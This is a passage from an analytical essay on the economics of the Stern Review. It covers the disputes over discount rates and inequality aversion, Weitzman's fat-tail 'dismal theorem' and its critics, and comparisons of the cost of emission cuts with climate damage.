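Nordhaus offered a thought experiment to show how strange a near-zero δ can be. In it, scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate system that will cost the world 0.01 percent of output every year from 2200 onwards. According to his working paper, a near-zero δ implies that people today should make a one-time payment of 15 percent of a year's world consumption, about $7 trillion, to remove it.

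The figure does not follow from the assumptions he states. With δ at 0.1 percent and a logarithmic utility function, the loss of welfare, starting roughly 193 years ahead and never ending, comes to

0.0001 × e^(−0.193) ÷ 0.001 = 0.082

Giving up a share x of one year's consumption lowers welfare by −ln(1 − x). Setting the two losses equal gives x = 7.9 percent, about half of what Nordhaus reported. (The answer would be 15 percent if the world population were twice as large in 2200, but he doesn't mention population growth in his example.) In the version published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in September 2007, he made the wrinkle ten times larger, 0.1 percent of consumption, and reported an answer of 56 percent of one year's consumption. The same formula gives that figure, so the published example is correct.

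Paying half a year's consumption to fix "a tiny wrinkle" looks less ridiculous once the losses are added up. With an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity can expect to last another thousand years, and over that time a yearly loss of 0.1 percent adds up to a whole year's consumption. But the payment makes sense only if people can be confident that the damage will persist for a millennium and that no later, richer generation will find a cheaper repair, and very few forecasts deserve that confidence.

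Nordhaus also claimed in the journal version that more than half of the Review's loss "now and forever" occurs after 2800. The Review's figures support this. Discounting the average losses of the high-climate scenario at 0.1 percent puts the halfway point of the total loss a little after 2800, six centuries beyond the last year that PAGE2002 models.

He also worried about what he called hair triggers. When distant events carry so much weight, a small change in the estimated probability of an event in 2400 can greatly change the best policy today. He imagined governments starting wars now to prevent a shift in the balance of power two centuries away. Few people would reason that way about war, but the example shows that using a low δ requires trustworthy forecasts.

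### How much should a generation save?

Partha Dasgupta of Cambridge University accepted a δ close to zero but objected to the Review's η. He calculated how much people would save if they applied the Review's values to all their decisions, assuming an economy in which capital earns 4 percent a year and nothing else raises output. With δ at 0.1 percent and η at 1, the Ramsey rule implies that consumption grows by 4 − 0.1 = 3.9 percent a year. Capital must grow equally fast, so people have to reinvest 3.9 of every 4 dollars they earn, or 97.5 percent of their income. The economics site Econlib wrote that consumption would fall from over 80 percent of GDP to 2.5 percent. Dasgupta called the result patently absurd, comparing it with Britain's actual saving rate of about 15 percent, and the Cato Institute (2006) quoted the passage with approval.

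In a reply that Econlib also reproduced, the Berkeley economist Brad DeLong argued that the absurdity comes from Dasgupta's model economy, in which people can get richer only by saving. In the real world, technology also improves, and much of the growth in future income requires no sacrifice today. According to DeLong, the correct comparison leaves people consuming 77.5 percent of output, which he called "far from absurd".

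DICE includes technical progress, so it is a fairer test than Dasgupta's simple economy. When Nordhaus ran it with Stern's parameters, the world's net saving rate almost doubled and consumption fell by about 14 percent, or $6 trillion a year. The increase in saving is far smaller than Dasgupta's figure suggests, but it is still more than any electorate would accept, so the objection holds in a weaker form.

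In *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates*, Kathryn Smith, an economist at Australia's Department of Climate Change, distinguishes two ways critics used the savings argument. She describes Dasgupta's objection as normative, meaning that nobody ought to save so much, and Weitzman's as descriptive, meaning that nobody does. Evidence about household saving directly supports Weitzman's objection, but it is weaker evidence against Stern, who never claimed to describe how households behave.

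A defender of the Review could propose applying its low discount rate only to climate policy and leaving the rest of the economy as it is. Nordhaus thought this a roundabout way to limit warming. If the aim is to stay below a dangerous temperature, he wrote, governments should adopt that limit directly, which would be cheaper and more transparent.

### Market rates and ethics

Nordhaus insists on market rates because they measure what future generations could gain from other investments, as well as because they reflect what people actually do. A dollar invested at 5 percent grows to about $130 in a century. At Stern's 1.4 percent, a dollar spent on cutting emissions is justified if it prevents about $4 of damage a century from now. An emission cut that costs a dollar today and prevents $50 of damage in a hundred years therefore passes Stern's test, but a dollar spent on schools or machines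 could leave the same people with $130. A generation that cares about its descendants should then choose the schools or machines.

This argument works only if someone makes the other investment and passes on the proceeds for a hundred years. No institution does this for the people whom climate change will hurt most, many of them in poor countries. Extra machines may also be poor compensation for a coast lost to the sea or a failed monsoon. Economists who want to use a market rate also have to choose which one, since shares have historically earned several times as much as safe government bonds.

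Stern came to think that markets offer almost no guidance on how to discount the future. In *Ethics equity and the economics of climate change* (2015), he calls it a basic error to take a discount rate from outside the analysis and apply it to climate policy. A market rate measures the value of small changes to an economy that everyone expects to keep growing, but climate change could alter that growth. If warming makes people in 2150 poorer than people today, consumption growth (g) turns negative over that period, and an extra dollar for them may be worth more than a dollar now. The discount rate then depends on the climate policy that economists are using it to choose.

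That objection is serious for severe warming, but it is weaker under the Review's own average figures, in which people in 2200 are still far richer than people today. The Review asked people to consume less so that descendants ten times as rich would not lose a seventh of their income, and Nordhaus found this "hardly" compelling ethically.

Dasgupta had the same concern when he recommended an η between 2 and 4. η measures how much more society values an extra dollar for a poor person than for a rich one. If one person has ten times the income of another, an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to the poorer person when η is 1, a hundred times as much when η is 2, and a thousand times as much when η is 3. If future people will be richer than people today, a strong dislike of inequality means doing less for them.

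Stern replied that anyone who really holds such a view should campaign for drastic redistribution from rich to poor countries today. The challenge is fair, since rich countries give away well under 1 percent of their income. But it can also be used against the Review, because governments that act as if η were low among people alive today have shown no sign of treating future generations as equals either.

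The deeper problem is that a single parameter in these models, η, sets aversion to inequality between generations, to inequality between people alive at the same time, and to risk. A higher η lowers the estimated loss by giving less weight to future people, who are richer. But it can also raise the estimate by giving more weight to poor regions, where most of the damage falls, and to the worst outcomes. DeLong, on Econlib, agreed with Dasgupta that the choice of η mattered most and thought the Review should have tested values from 1 to 5.

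Stern's colleague Dietz and his co-authors wrote that reasonable people can differ over ethics, "but that does not mean any old assumption will do". They also denied that the case for action rested mainly on the modelled total.

### What happens when δ and η change

In the postscript that followed the Review, Stern's team tried other values. Ackerman collected the results.

| Pure time preference (δ) | η | Loss, baseline climate, all effects |
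|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 10.9% |
| 1.5% | 1 | 3.3% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 3.4% |

Either change removes about two-thirds of the loss. Weitzman's formula discounts a future percentage of income at r minus g, which is 1.5 percent in the second row and 1.4 percent in the third, so the two results are nearly equal. The team stressed that the remaining 3 percent loss was still larger than the 1 percent cost of emission cuts. Weitzman called the exercise "halfhearted" and read it as evidence that the result was fragile.

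Each of these tests changes one parameter, but most critics wanted to raise both. With δ at 1.5 percent and η at 2, the gap between r and g is 2.8 percent. A rough calculation from the Review's average losses and population figures then gives a loss of a little over 1 percent, about the same as the cost of the policy. Raising both parameters therefore removes the margin by which losses exceed the policy's cost, although the Review's conclusion holds when only one is raised.

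The economist Kenneth Arrow viewed the Review much more favourably, although he rejected its discount rate. He set η at 2, used the high-climate scenario and, Ackerman reports, found that the benefits of Stern's programme exceeded its costs for any δ below 8.5 percent. Nobody had proposed a rate that high, so the dispute over discounting seemed not to affect the case for the programme.

Arrow's result depends on how he simplified climate damage, as a constant reduction in growth from 1.3 to 1.2 percent a year, starting at once. On that path the loss passes 1 percent within about a decade and reaches roughly 4 percent by 2050 and 9 percent by 2100. The Review's averages for the scenario are below 1 percent in 2050 and 2.9 percent in 2100. Arrow therefore placed much of the damage earlier, when discounting barely reduces it. With the Review's timing, the break-even δ drops to around 2 or 3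 percent, within the range economists were debating.

### Discount rates in practice

Economists now favour lower rates than they did when Stern wrote. In 2001 Weitzman published a survey of 2,160 economists whose average recommendation was about 4 percent. For *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp and three colleagues asked about 200 experts on discounting which rate governments should use for long-term projects. The median answer was 2 percent, and more than nine in ten were comfortable with some rate between 1 and 3 percent. The experts' median δ was 0.5 percent, although the most common value was zero, and their median η was 1. Stern's values no longer look unusual among these experts, although his rate is still below the median.

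The British Treasury published the Review but did not adopt its discount rate. The Treasury's Green Book, the official manual for appraising public projects, had recommended 3.5 percent since 2003, based on a δ of 1.5 percent, an η of 1 and growth of 2 percent. The rate falls in steps for distant effects, to 2.5 percent after 75 years and 1 percent after 300. Ackerman thought this decline matters less than it appears to, because the higher rates of the early decades have already removed most of the value of distant effects. In 2008 the Treasury added a lower schedule of rates, starting at 3 percent, for projects that could cause very large and irreversible transfers of wealth between generations. The 2022 edition kept 3.5 percent as the standard rate.

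American policy moved further toward low discount rates and then reversed. In 2003, the White House budget office told federal agencies in Circular A-4 to discount future costs and benefits at 3 and 7 percent. The Biden administration replaced these rates in November 2023 with a rate of 2 percent that declines for the distant future. A month later, the Environmental Protection Agency put the social cost of carbon, the damage from one more ton of CO2, at about $190 with a 2 percent rate. The same method gave about $120 at 2.5 percent and $340 at 1.5 percent. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to bring back the 2003 circular and disbanded the interagency group that had set the government's estimates of the social cost of carbon.

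The table shows what these rates do to $1,000 of damage a century from now, with continuous compounding as in Weitzman's formula.

| Source of the rate | Rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Stern Review | 1.4% | $247 |
| Median expert in 2018 | 2% | $135 |
| Circular A-4 of 2003, lower rate | 3% | $50 |
| Green Book | 3.5%, falling to 2.5% | $49 |
| Weitzman's "trio of twos" | 6% | $2.50 |
| Circular A-4 of 2003, higher rate | 7% | $0.90 |

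In Barrage and Nordhaus's 2024 version of DICE, δ is 0.1 percent and η is 0.95, almost exactly the pair Nordhaus criticised in 2006. With growth of about 2 percent, the Ramsey rule gives a rate of 2 percent for a risk-free investment. Barrage and Nordhaus add a risk premium of 2.5 points, so they still discount the benefits of emission cuts at about 4.5 percent in the near term. Their social cost of carbon is $32 per ton of CO2 at a constant rate of 5 percent and $176 at 2 percent.

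They chose the premium by assuming that emission cuts, like shares, pay off more when the economy does well, though the link is only about half as strong. This is plausible for ordinary damage, because a richer world emits more and has more to lose. But if the cuts are worth most in a future that climate change has ruined, they work like insurance, and the premium should be negative.

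## Weitzman's argument that the case rests on the risk of disaster

Weitzman's review of the Stern Review centers on the idea that emission cuts work like insurance. He rejected Stern's formal model because he could not see how the policy recommendations followed from PAGE2002 and thought the values of δ and η were "extreme lower bounds" that did not reflect most people's preferences. But he believed economists could turn the Review's informal warnings of disaster into a sound argument that might justify some of Stern's conclusions.

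Weitzman came close to saying that Stern was right for the wrong reasons, but he wrote that history would judge whether the Review's economics was more wrong or more right and, if right, whether for the right reasons. He credited Stern with drawing attention to the risk of disaster and with supporting a price on carbon. But he faulted him for giving readers the impression that mainstream economics firmly supported conclusions that depended on controversial assumptions.

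### Two routes to a lower discount rate

Weitzman first showed that an economist could get close to Stern's discount rate without accepting Stern's ethics. Suppose she thinks 6 percent and 1.4 percent are equally likely to be correct. To find the present value of future damage, she should average the present values that the two rates produce, rather than the rates themselves. A $1,000 loss a century from now is worth about $2.50 today at 6 percent and $247 at 1.4 percent. The average is about $125, which corresponds to a single rate of about 2 percent. Averaging the rates would give 3.7 percent, which would value the loss at only about $25.

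The general formula is

r(t) = −ln(Σ p e^(−rt)) ÷ t

where p is the probability that a given rate r is correct and t is the number of years ahead. The high rates shrink their own contribution to almost nothing, so the lowest rate dominates in the end. In this example the effective rate starts at 3.7 percent and falls to 2.1 percent over a century and 1.7 percent over two.

The result depends on the probability assigned to Stern's rate. If that probability is one in ten instead of one in two, the effective rate over a century is 3.6 percent. The method works best for uncertainty about facts, such as how productive capital will be in 2100. But part of the dispute between Stern and his critics was about ethics, and it is less clear what a probability-weighted average of moral positions means.

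The second route starts from the choice of market rate. Historically, shares have returned about 7 percent a year and short-term government bonds about 1 percent. Investors demand a higher return from shares because shares tend to do badly when everyone is poorer. An investment whose payoff is unrelated to the state of the economy doesn't carry that risk, so economists should discount it at the safe rate.

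Most climate models, including PAGE2002, calculate damage as a percentage of output. Under this formula, damage rises and falls with the economy, so the modeller should use the 7 percent discount rate. Weitzman thought economists had adopted the formula mainly because it was convenient. Warming mostly harms what he called the "outdoor" parts of the economy, such as farms, coasts and natural landscapes. Future growth will come mostly from "indoor" activities such as computing and medicine, and progress in those will not stop the sea from flooding Bangladesh.

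Weitzman tried a correlation of 0.5 between the payoff from emission cuts and the economy as a whole. Averaging the two discount factors over a century, e^(−7) and e^(−1), gives an effective rate of 1.7 percent, close to Stern's 1.4 percent. Even a correlation of 0.9 would give only 3.3 percent. With a correlation of 0.5, Weitzman's formula starts at 4 percent, near Barrage and Nordhaus's near-term rate of about 4.5 percent, and takes a hundred years to fall to 1.7 percent.

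Weitzman admitted that this result holds only with the observed returns of 1 percent on safe assets and 7 percent on shares, which standard theory cannot explain. With δ at 2 percent, η at 2, and growth averaging 2 percent with a standard deviation of 2 percent, the theory predicts returns of 5.9 percent on safe assets and 6 percent on shares. The correlation then makes almost no difference, and the slow climate-policy ramp is again best. To make the theory fit the observed returns, he would have needed a δ of 151 percent a year and an η of 150.

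Weitzman concluded that the right discount rate was perhaps between 2 and 4 percent, which implied less urgency than Stern saw but more than his critics did. In Weitzman's example with two dates, if the economy grows by 2 percent a year, Stern's policy pays for itself at any rate below 3.6 percent, which covers most of that range but not the top.

### From unknown parameters to an infinite loss

Some economists think investors accept low returns on safe assets because they fear disasters too rare to appear in the historical record. Weitzman applied this idea to climate change.

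He began with an economy in which growth follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a known average and a known spread of 2 percent each. An extra dollar is worth more after a bad year than after a good one. Relative to a dollar today, its expected value is

exp(−ημ + ½η²σ²)

where μ is average growth and σ is its standard deviation. With η at 2, the first term in the brackets is −0.04 and the second, which reflects risk, is only 0.0008. Ordinary risk hardly matters.

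Then he supposed that economists have to estimate both the average and the spread from limited experience. The true spread may be larger than their estimate, so they must average over many possible bell curves, some of them very wide. The result is a Student-t distribution. It closely resembles a normal distribution in the middle but has a fat tail, so the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get worse. Under a normal distribution with a known spread, the chance of a result six standard deviations below average is about one in a billion. If economists know the average but estimate the spread from ten observations, the chance is about one in 15,000.

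The last step is to account for welfare. When η is 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth. The second fall is twice as large as the first on the model's logarithmic scale. Far out in the tail of the distribution based on ten observations, doubling the fall makes it about a thousand times less likely but squares the value of an extra dollar. For large enough falls, the rise in value always outweighs the drop in likelihood, so the expected value of an extra dollar (its expected marginal utility) is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but the expected value stays infinite for any finite number of them.

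Weitzman took the infinity as a reason for governments to ask how much insurance to buy against a small chance of ruin. Economists had mostly asked how to spread consumption between the present and a richer future. People can deal with mild warming by saving more, building sea walls and buying air conditioners. But he estimated from the IPCC's 2007 projections that the world had a roughly 3 percent chance of warming by more than 6°C within a century, and a higher chance after that. No ordinary savings could make up for the loss of most of the natural world.

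### The back-door charge

Weitzman suspected that the same fear had influenced the Review's choice of parameters. As he read it, Stern's team thought it immoral to leave later generations exposed to catastrophe when one or two percent of GDP a year could greatly reduce the danger. Standard models did not account for this concern, so he thought the team chose a low δ and a low η, which gave all future damage enough weight that the model's optimal policy was deep emissions cuts. He called this going through "the back door" and wanted economists to model the disaster directly, with a small and very uncertain probability.

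This is speculation about motives, and the ethical case that Ramsey and Cline made long before the Review explains the choice of δ more simply. PAGE2002 also included some of the risk directly, in its catastrophe term. The charge is stronger against η. Weitzman pointed out that the Review's concern for the world's poor implies a high η, while its concern for richer descendants requires a low one.

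Policy also depends on whether the case for early action rests on a low discount rate or on insurance against disaster. A low discount rate makes it more valuable to prevent any distant loss, whether mild or severe. Insurance is useful only if it makes the worst outcomes less likely or less harmful, and emission cuts are not the only way to do that.

### A slower programme than Stern's

Weitzman did not endorse the pace of Stern's emissions cuts. He estimated that Stern's target required the world to cut emissions by about 3 percent a year, starting almost at once. Temperatures would then rise by about 2°C over the next century and eventually level off at about 3°C. Under the gradual policy that most economists preferred, he expected temperatures to rise by 2.5°C after a century and to continue rising well past 3°C.

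Weitzman proposed a middle course in which governments would steadily tighten emission limits over the next decade or two and pay for research into the early signs of a climate disaster, such as melting ice sheets. They would also plan emergency responses. One option was geoengineering, such as spreading particles in the upper atmosphere to imitate the cooling effect of a volcanic eruption. If later evidence justified drastic emission cuts, governments could make them then.

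Weitzman conceded that the warning might come too late for this plan to work, or that nothing practical could be done in response. In that case, he wrote, the world should "stop stalling" and cut emissions drastically. Stern already believed that a warning would come too late, but Weitzman wanted evidence first.

Weitzman's later work makes waiting look riskier. In 2009 he described delays of several centuries between emissions and their full effect on temperature. By the time a warning arrived, much of the gas that would cause the disaster could already be in the air. Emission cuts would then act too slowly, so the plan would depend heavily on emergency cooling, whose side effects he described as largely unknown.

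### The dismal theorem

The general version of the argument appeared in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), where Weitzman called it the dismal theorem. He illustrated it with estimates of climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of CO2. Averaging 22 published studies, he put the chance of a sensitivity above 7°C at about 5 percent and above 10°C at about 1 percent. He then added the greenhouse gases that warming itself would release from thawing soils, using the formula

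S = 1.2 ÷ (1 − f)

where S is the sensitivity in degrees and f measures how strongly warming reinforces itself. A sensitivity of 7°C corresponds to an f of about 0.83. Adding 0.067 for the extra gases raises the sensitivity to 11.5°C. The same addition turns 10°C into 22.6°C, because a small change in f matters enormously when f is close to 1. He rounded the results to a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C, which he called "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

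To avoid an infinite result, Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption below which society does not survive. He tied it to the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. He put this value at about 100 times yearly consumption for an individual, and thought it might be 1,000 times or more for civilisation. Under his theorem, as this value, λ, grows without limit, so does the amount people today should give up for one guaranteed unit of future consumption. This holds for any finite amount of data.

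In his example, λ is 1,000, η is 2 and the chance of a life-ending catastrophe is 0.5 percent. Ignoring discounting, society would give up 83 percent of its consumption to remove the risk. His equations reduce in this case to

share given up = pλ ÷ (1 + pλ)

where p is the probability of catastrophe. The table uses this formula for other values.

| Probability of catastrophe | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 |
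|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 33% |
| 0.005% | 0.5% | 5% |

Only the product of p and λ matters, and nobody knows either number well. At best, Weitzman hoped to know λ to within a factor of ten. A finite λ therefore removes the infinity but does not give a reliable answer. Weitzman made this point in reply to critics who dismissed the theorem as a mathematical trick.

Weitzman wanted people who use models like PAGE2002 to sample the worst cases deliberately, including losses of up to 99 percent of consumption or more. A thousand random runs will usually miss an outcome with a one-in-ten-thousand chance, and most damage formulas were never meant for extreme warming.

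Weitzman accepted that the theorem might also apply to other dangers, including asteroids, engineered organisms and "runaway computer systems". He considered climate change more worrying than the others but admitted that this might be "little more than raw intuition".

### What the critics accepted and rejected

Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), arguing that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He expanded the argument in a draft paper, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). Besides a fat tail, the theorem requires a utility function in which losing all consumption is infinitely bad. Nordhaus thought this absurd, because society would then have to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 to the power of a million.

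His second objection was that the theorem leaves out policy. A government cannot choose a policy from an infinite expected loss alone, because the best policy depends on how much each measure reduces the loss. For example, if nothing can stop the very worst asteroids, they should not affect how much a government spends on asteroid defence.

Nordhaus also disputed the temperature estimates. Averaging the upper limits of 22 studies, as Weitzman had done, overstates the uncertainty if the studies contain independent evidence. For example, if one sample has ten observations and another has 10,000, averaging their margins of error gives a result about eighteen times wider than pooling the data. Nordhaus calculated from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core records that climate sensitivity was very unlikely to exceed about 12°C. Weitzman had already answered that a limit on temperature does not limit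 the damage. Even a 12°C ceiling provides little comfort, because no one knows what that much warming would do to human welfare.

In another test, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and measured how quickly falls became rarer as they grew larger. In a typical case, with an exponent of 3, consumption is one-eighth as likely to fall to half a given level as to fall to that level. He concluded that expected marginal utility would then become infinite only if η were at least 4, which is higher than most economists assume.

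That threshold appears to be too high by one. When η is 3, halving consumption makes an extra dollar eight times as valuable, which exactly offsets the lower probability, so expected marginal utility is already infinite. Nordhaus estimated the exponent for the worst collapses at around 2.3, which would lower the threshold to the same value, within the range of 2 to 4 that Dasgupta recommended for η. These estimates are imprecise, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. National collapses are also a poor guide to a global one, in which no unaffected countries would be left to trade or send aid, so the historical record neither confirms the theorem nor rules it out.

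In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, the MIT economist Pindyck (2010) agreed that "100 percent of GDP" was useless as policy advice. He thought that the value of an extra dollar should become very large, but not infinite, as consumption approaches zero. To see what difference this makes, he compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution of warming, each with about a 10 percent chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The chance of exceeding 10°C is 0.7 percent with the thin tail and 4.1 percent with the fat one. His severe damage formula removes 91 percent of consumption at 10°C.

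The table applies Pindyck's formulas with η set to 2. It shows the average value of an extra dollar, relative to its value in a world without warming, if that value stops rising at a given temperature.

| Value of a dollar stops rising at | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

The shape of the tail makes almost no difference when the limit is 10°C. With a lower limit, the case for emission cuts is stronger with the thin tail, because it puts more probability on moderately severe warming. Pindyck stressed this possibility. But the fat-tail column supports Weitzman's point that the answer depends on a limit nobody knows how to set. Pindyck knew of no data that could show which distribution was correct, and he accepted that policymakers should pay much more attention to extreme outcomes.

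Dietz (2011) tested the argument in *High impact, low probability?* by putting fat-tailed distributions for climate sensitivity and economic damage into the PAGE model. His welfare estimates depended strongly on the tails, but pure time preference could still matter under plausible assumptions. This contradicts the strongest reading of Weitzman's theorem, that the risk of disaster makes the dispute over discounting secondary.

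Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the "simple basic ideas" behind his approach than to the technicalities. Those ideas have held up better than his result that the expected loss is infinite. Nordhaus distinguished problems in which rare events greatly affect the best policy from problems that have no best policy, and he said climate change was not in the second group. A planner deciding how close to a fault line people can build should consider earthquakes that happen once in a thousand years as well as once in a hundred. If the safe distance stops growing as she considers rarer earthquakes, she can choose one. Climate policy probably resembles this case, except that nobody has measured the risk of rare climate disasters. Stern later moved his argument towards risk, but the amount worth spending to insure against disaster still depends on how much each dollar spent on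 cutting emissions reduces the danger.

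## Comparing the cost of action with the cost of inaction

Stern's team estimated that holding greenhouse gases at 550 ppm of CO2 equivalent would cost about 1 percent of world GDP in 2050. They reached this figure both by adding up the costs of individual technologies and by comparing models of the whole economy.

### Two routes to 1 percent

Dennis Anderson, an energy economist at Imperial College London, made the estimate in chapter 9. He took a forecast of world energy use and chose a mix of technologies that could meet it with much lower emissions, including renewables, nuclear power and power stations that capture and bury their CO2. He then calculated how much more each technology would cost than the fossil fuel it would replace. New technologies usually get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience, so he assumed costs would fall as output grew. Nobody knew how fast these costs would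 fall or what oil and gas would cost, so he drew the values at random thousands of times, much as Hope did for climate damage.

| | 2015 | 2025 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost per ton of CO2 | $61 | $33 | $22 |
| Tons cut in that year | 2.2 billion | 10.7 billion | 42.6 billion |
| Total cost | $134 billion | $349 billion | $930 billion |
| Share of world GDP | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The cost per ton falls by almost two-thirds, but the total cost rises because the world cuts nearly twenty times as many tons. In Stern's slides for the Foundation for Science and Technology (2006), the cost in 2050 ranges from −1 to +3.5 percent of GDP. A negative cost means the cleaner energy system is cheaper, which can happen if oil becomes expensive or efficient machines save more than they cost.

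Anderson's method is easy to check, but it treats energy as separate from the rest of the economy. When energy becomes more expensive, households buy different things and firms invest differently. Chapter 10 therefore surveyed models that include these reactions. Their cost estimates also centred on 1 percent of GDP in 2050, with a range of 3 percentage points either way.

Much of that range comes from the modellers' assumptions. The chapter drew on work by Terry Barker and colleagues at Cambridge University, who compared published results statistically. Stabilisation lowered world GDP in 2030 by 3.4 percent under the least favourable assumptions and raised it by 3.9 percent under the most favourable. Assuming that governments use carbon tax revenue to cut other taxes raised the GDP estimate by 1.9 percentage points, and assuming that a carbon price speeds up innovation raised it by 1.3.

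Both estimates assume sensible policy. Dietz and Stern (2008) explain in *Why economic analysis supports strong action on climate change* that the team asked what cuts could cost "if the world acts quickly and flexibly", not what they would cost if governments delayed. Stern warns in his slides that waiting ten years almost doubles the annual rate at which emissions must then fall.

### What the two percentages measure

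Newspapers and politicians compared the 1 percent with the loss of 5 to 20 percent, but Anderson's 1 percent is the cost in 2050 alone, while the loss is a balanced growth equivalent, which covers damage in every future year.

Tol and Yohe (2006), in *A Review of the Stern Review*, objected that ending the cost estimates at 2050 leaves out the most expensive part of the programme. They cited EMF21, a comparison of models by Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum, in which the average cost was 2.2 percent of GDP in 2050 and 6.4 percent in 2100. Including gases other than CO2 lowered these averages to 1.4 and 4.8 percent.

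The Review's near-zero pure time preference makes this objection more serious. With a constant population, only about 4 percent of the weight in the team's formula falls before 2050, and 91 percent falls after 2100. If abatement cost 6.4 percent of GDP in 2100 and every year after, its balanced growth equivalent would be about 6 percent, which exceeds the Review's lower estimate of the damage but not the 11 percent estimate that includes health and ecosystems. But the cost would stay at 6.4 percent only if engineers found nothing cheaper for centuries, which is at least as doubtful as the team's assumption that damage stays at its 2200 level forever.

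Tol and Yohe also pointed out that emission cuts slow climate change without preventing all of it, so the benefit of action must be smaller than the cost of inaction. Figures in Chapter 13 of the Review roughly illustrate the difference. One more ton of CO2 does about $85 of damage under business as usual and still does about $30 on a path to 550 ppm.

PAGE2002 allows a rough estimate of the loss that would remain under Stern's programme. The model's average damage is 2.6 percent of output at 3.9°C. At 550 ppm, warming might level off near 3°C. At that temperature, the model's average damage exponent of 1.8 gives a loss of about 1.6 percent. The programme would therefore reduce the modelled loss from about 11 percent to between 1 and 2 percent, saving roughly 9 points at a cost of 1. With a pure time preference of 1.5 percent, business as usual costs only 3.3 percent. The programme prevents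 only part of that loss, so the margin is much narrower than comparing 3.3 with 1 suggests.

Some risk of disaster also remains. In a lecture to the American Economic Association in January 2008, Stern gave the chances of eventually passing 5°C of warming at different greenhouse gas concentrations, based on modelling by Britain's Hadley Centre.

| Greenhouse gases stabilise at | Chance of more than 4°C | Chance of more than 5°C |
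|---|---|---|
| 450 ppm | 3% | 1% |
| 550 ppm | 24% | 7% |
| 650 ppm | 58% | 24% |
| 750 ppm | 82% | 47% |

A 7 percent chance of 5°C of warming is a large risk to still face after paying for the policy, but without the policy the chance could be nearly 50 percent.

Chapter 13 estimates the net benefit of moving the world onto the 550 ppm path at about $2.5 trillion in present value, roughly 5 percent of one year's world output at the time. The Review describes this as the gain from strong policies adopted that year, so it cannot be compared directly with a loss that continues forever.

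### Better than nothing, or best?

A policy can be far better than doing nothing and still be a poor choice. Suppose a government can choose among three programmes with these invented costs and losses, expressed as percentages of consumption.

| Policy | Cost of cuts | Remaining damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Mild cuts | 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Strong cuts | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
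| Drastic cuts | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Drastic cuts leave people 3 points better off than doing nothing, but strong cuts leave them 5.5 points better off. Going from strong to drastic cuts costs another 3.5 points and prevents only 1 point of damage. A government that compares drastic cuts only with doing nothing would miss that strong cuts are better. The same reasoning could also lead it to settle for mild cuts, even though further cuts would prevent more damage than they cost.

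Mendelsohn said the Review considered only its own programme and doing nothing, and so ignored the possibility of a better option between them. His comment appears in *Stern Review Strikes Out with Professional Economists*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that campaigns against climate regulation.

Dietz and Stern replied that chapter 13 does compare targets. It compares the risk that each step from 750 down to 400 ppm would remove with the estimated extra cost. The team concluded that targets above 550 ppm would save little money and add a lot of risk, while costs would rise steeply towards 450 ppm. This is the right kind of comparison, but it rests largely on judgment, and the team did not calculate the concentration below which further reductions would no longer be worth their cost.

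Tol and Yohe suspected that the Review's own numbers justified a stricter target. They read Anderson's results as showing that the cost of cutting one more ton of CO2 would fall from about $98 in 2005 to $26 in 2050. If emitting that ton does $85 of damage, and more in later decades, governments should cut emissions much more than Stern proposed.

But the $85 applies only under business as usual. Once the world is on the 550 ppm path, the damage is $30 a ton, close to the cost of $26. The $30 would rise over the following decades, so the figures still support somewhat deeper cuts by mid-century, but they don't show that the target was badly wrong. Anderson's costs were also averages, and cutting the next ton usually costs more than the average. In a reply, Dietz, Anderson and colleagues (2007) wrote that Tol and Yohe's criticism of the cost calculations rested on "basic confusions and misconceptions".

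Despite these objections, Tol and Yohe thought governments should start cutting emissions immediately. Their argument doesn't depend on an estimate of total damage. Any limit on warming implies a limit on the total CO2 the world can emit, so each ton emitted today leaves less for later. Emissions therefore have a price from the start, and the cheapest way to stay within the limit always includes some cuts now. However, these first cuts could be much smaller than Stern's.

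### Were the costs too low?

Weitzman complained that the Review consistently leaned towards optimistic assumptions about the cost of emission cuts and pessimistic ones about climate damage. Mendelsohn agreed, and in a 2008 article he calculated that Stern's programme would cost $16 trillion a year by 2050, or about 15 percent of world GDP. He multiplied a cost of $400 a ton by cuts of 40 billion tons.

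Dietz and Stern found that Mendelsohn had multiplied a cost per ton of carbon ($400) by tons of CO2 (40 billion), which inflated the result by a factor of 3.7. He had also used the top of the Review's range. The central estimate of $25 per ton of CO2 gives a total of $1 trillion, and even the upper estimate of $100 gives $4 trillion, or 3.6 percent of GDP.

In the same issue of the journal, John Weyant, who directed the Energy Modeling Forum, argued that the cost could reach 10 percent of GDP. Dietz and Stern answered that this would require an average cost of $1,000 per ton of CO2, far more than most low-carbon technologies cost. But by their own figures, $4 trillion is 3.6 percent of GDP, so 10 percent is about $11 trillion, or $280 for each of the 40 billion tons of CO2. That is about $1,000 per ton of carbon, so they seem to have confused tons of carbon with tons of CO2, the same mistake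 they had found in Mendelsohn's article.

Their reply is weaker at $280 a ton, because some of the technologies on their list, especially solar power, probably cost more than that at the time. They are still right that models with very high cost estimates often include no way to replace fossil fuels, so emissions can fall only if growth does.

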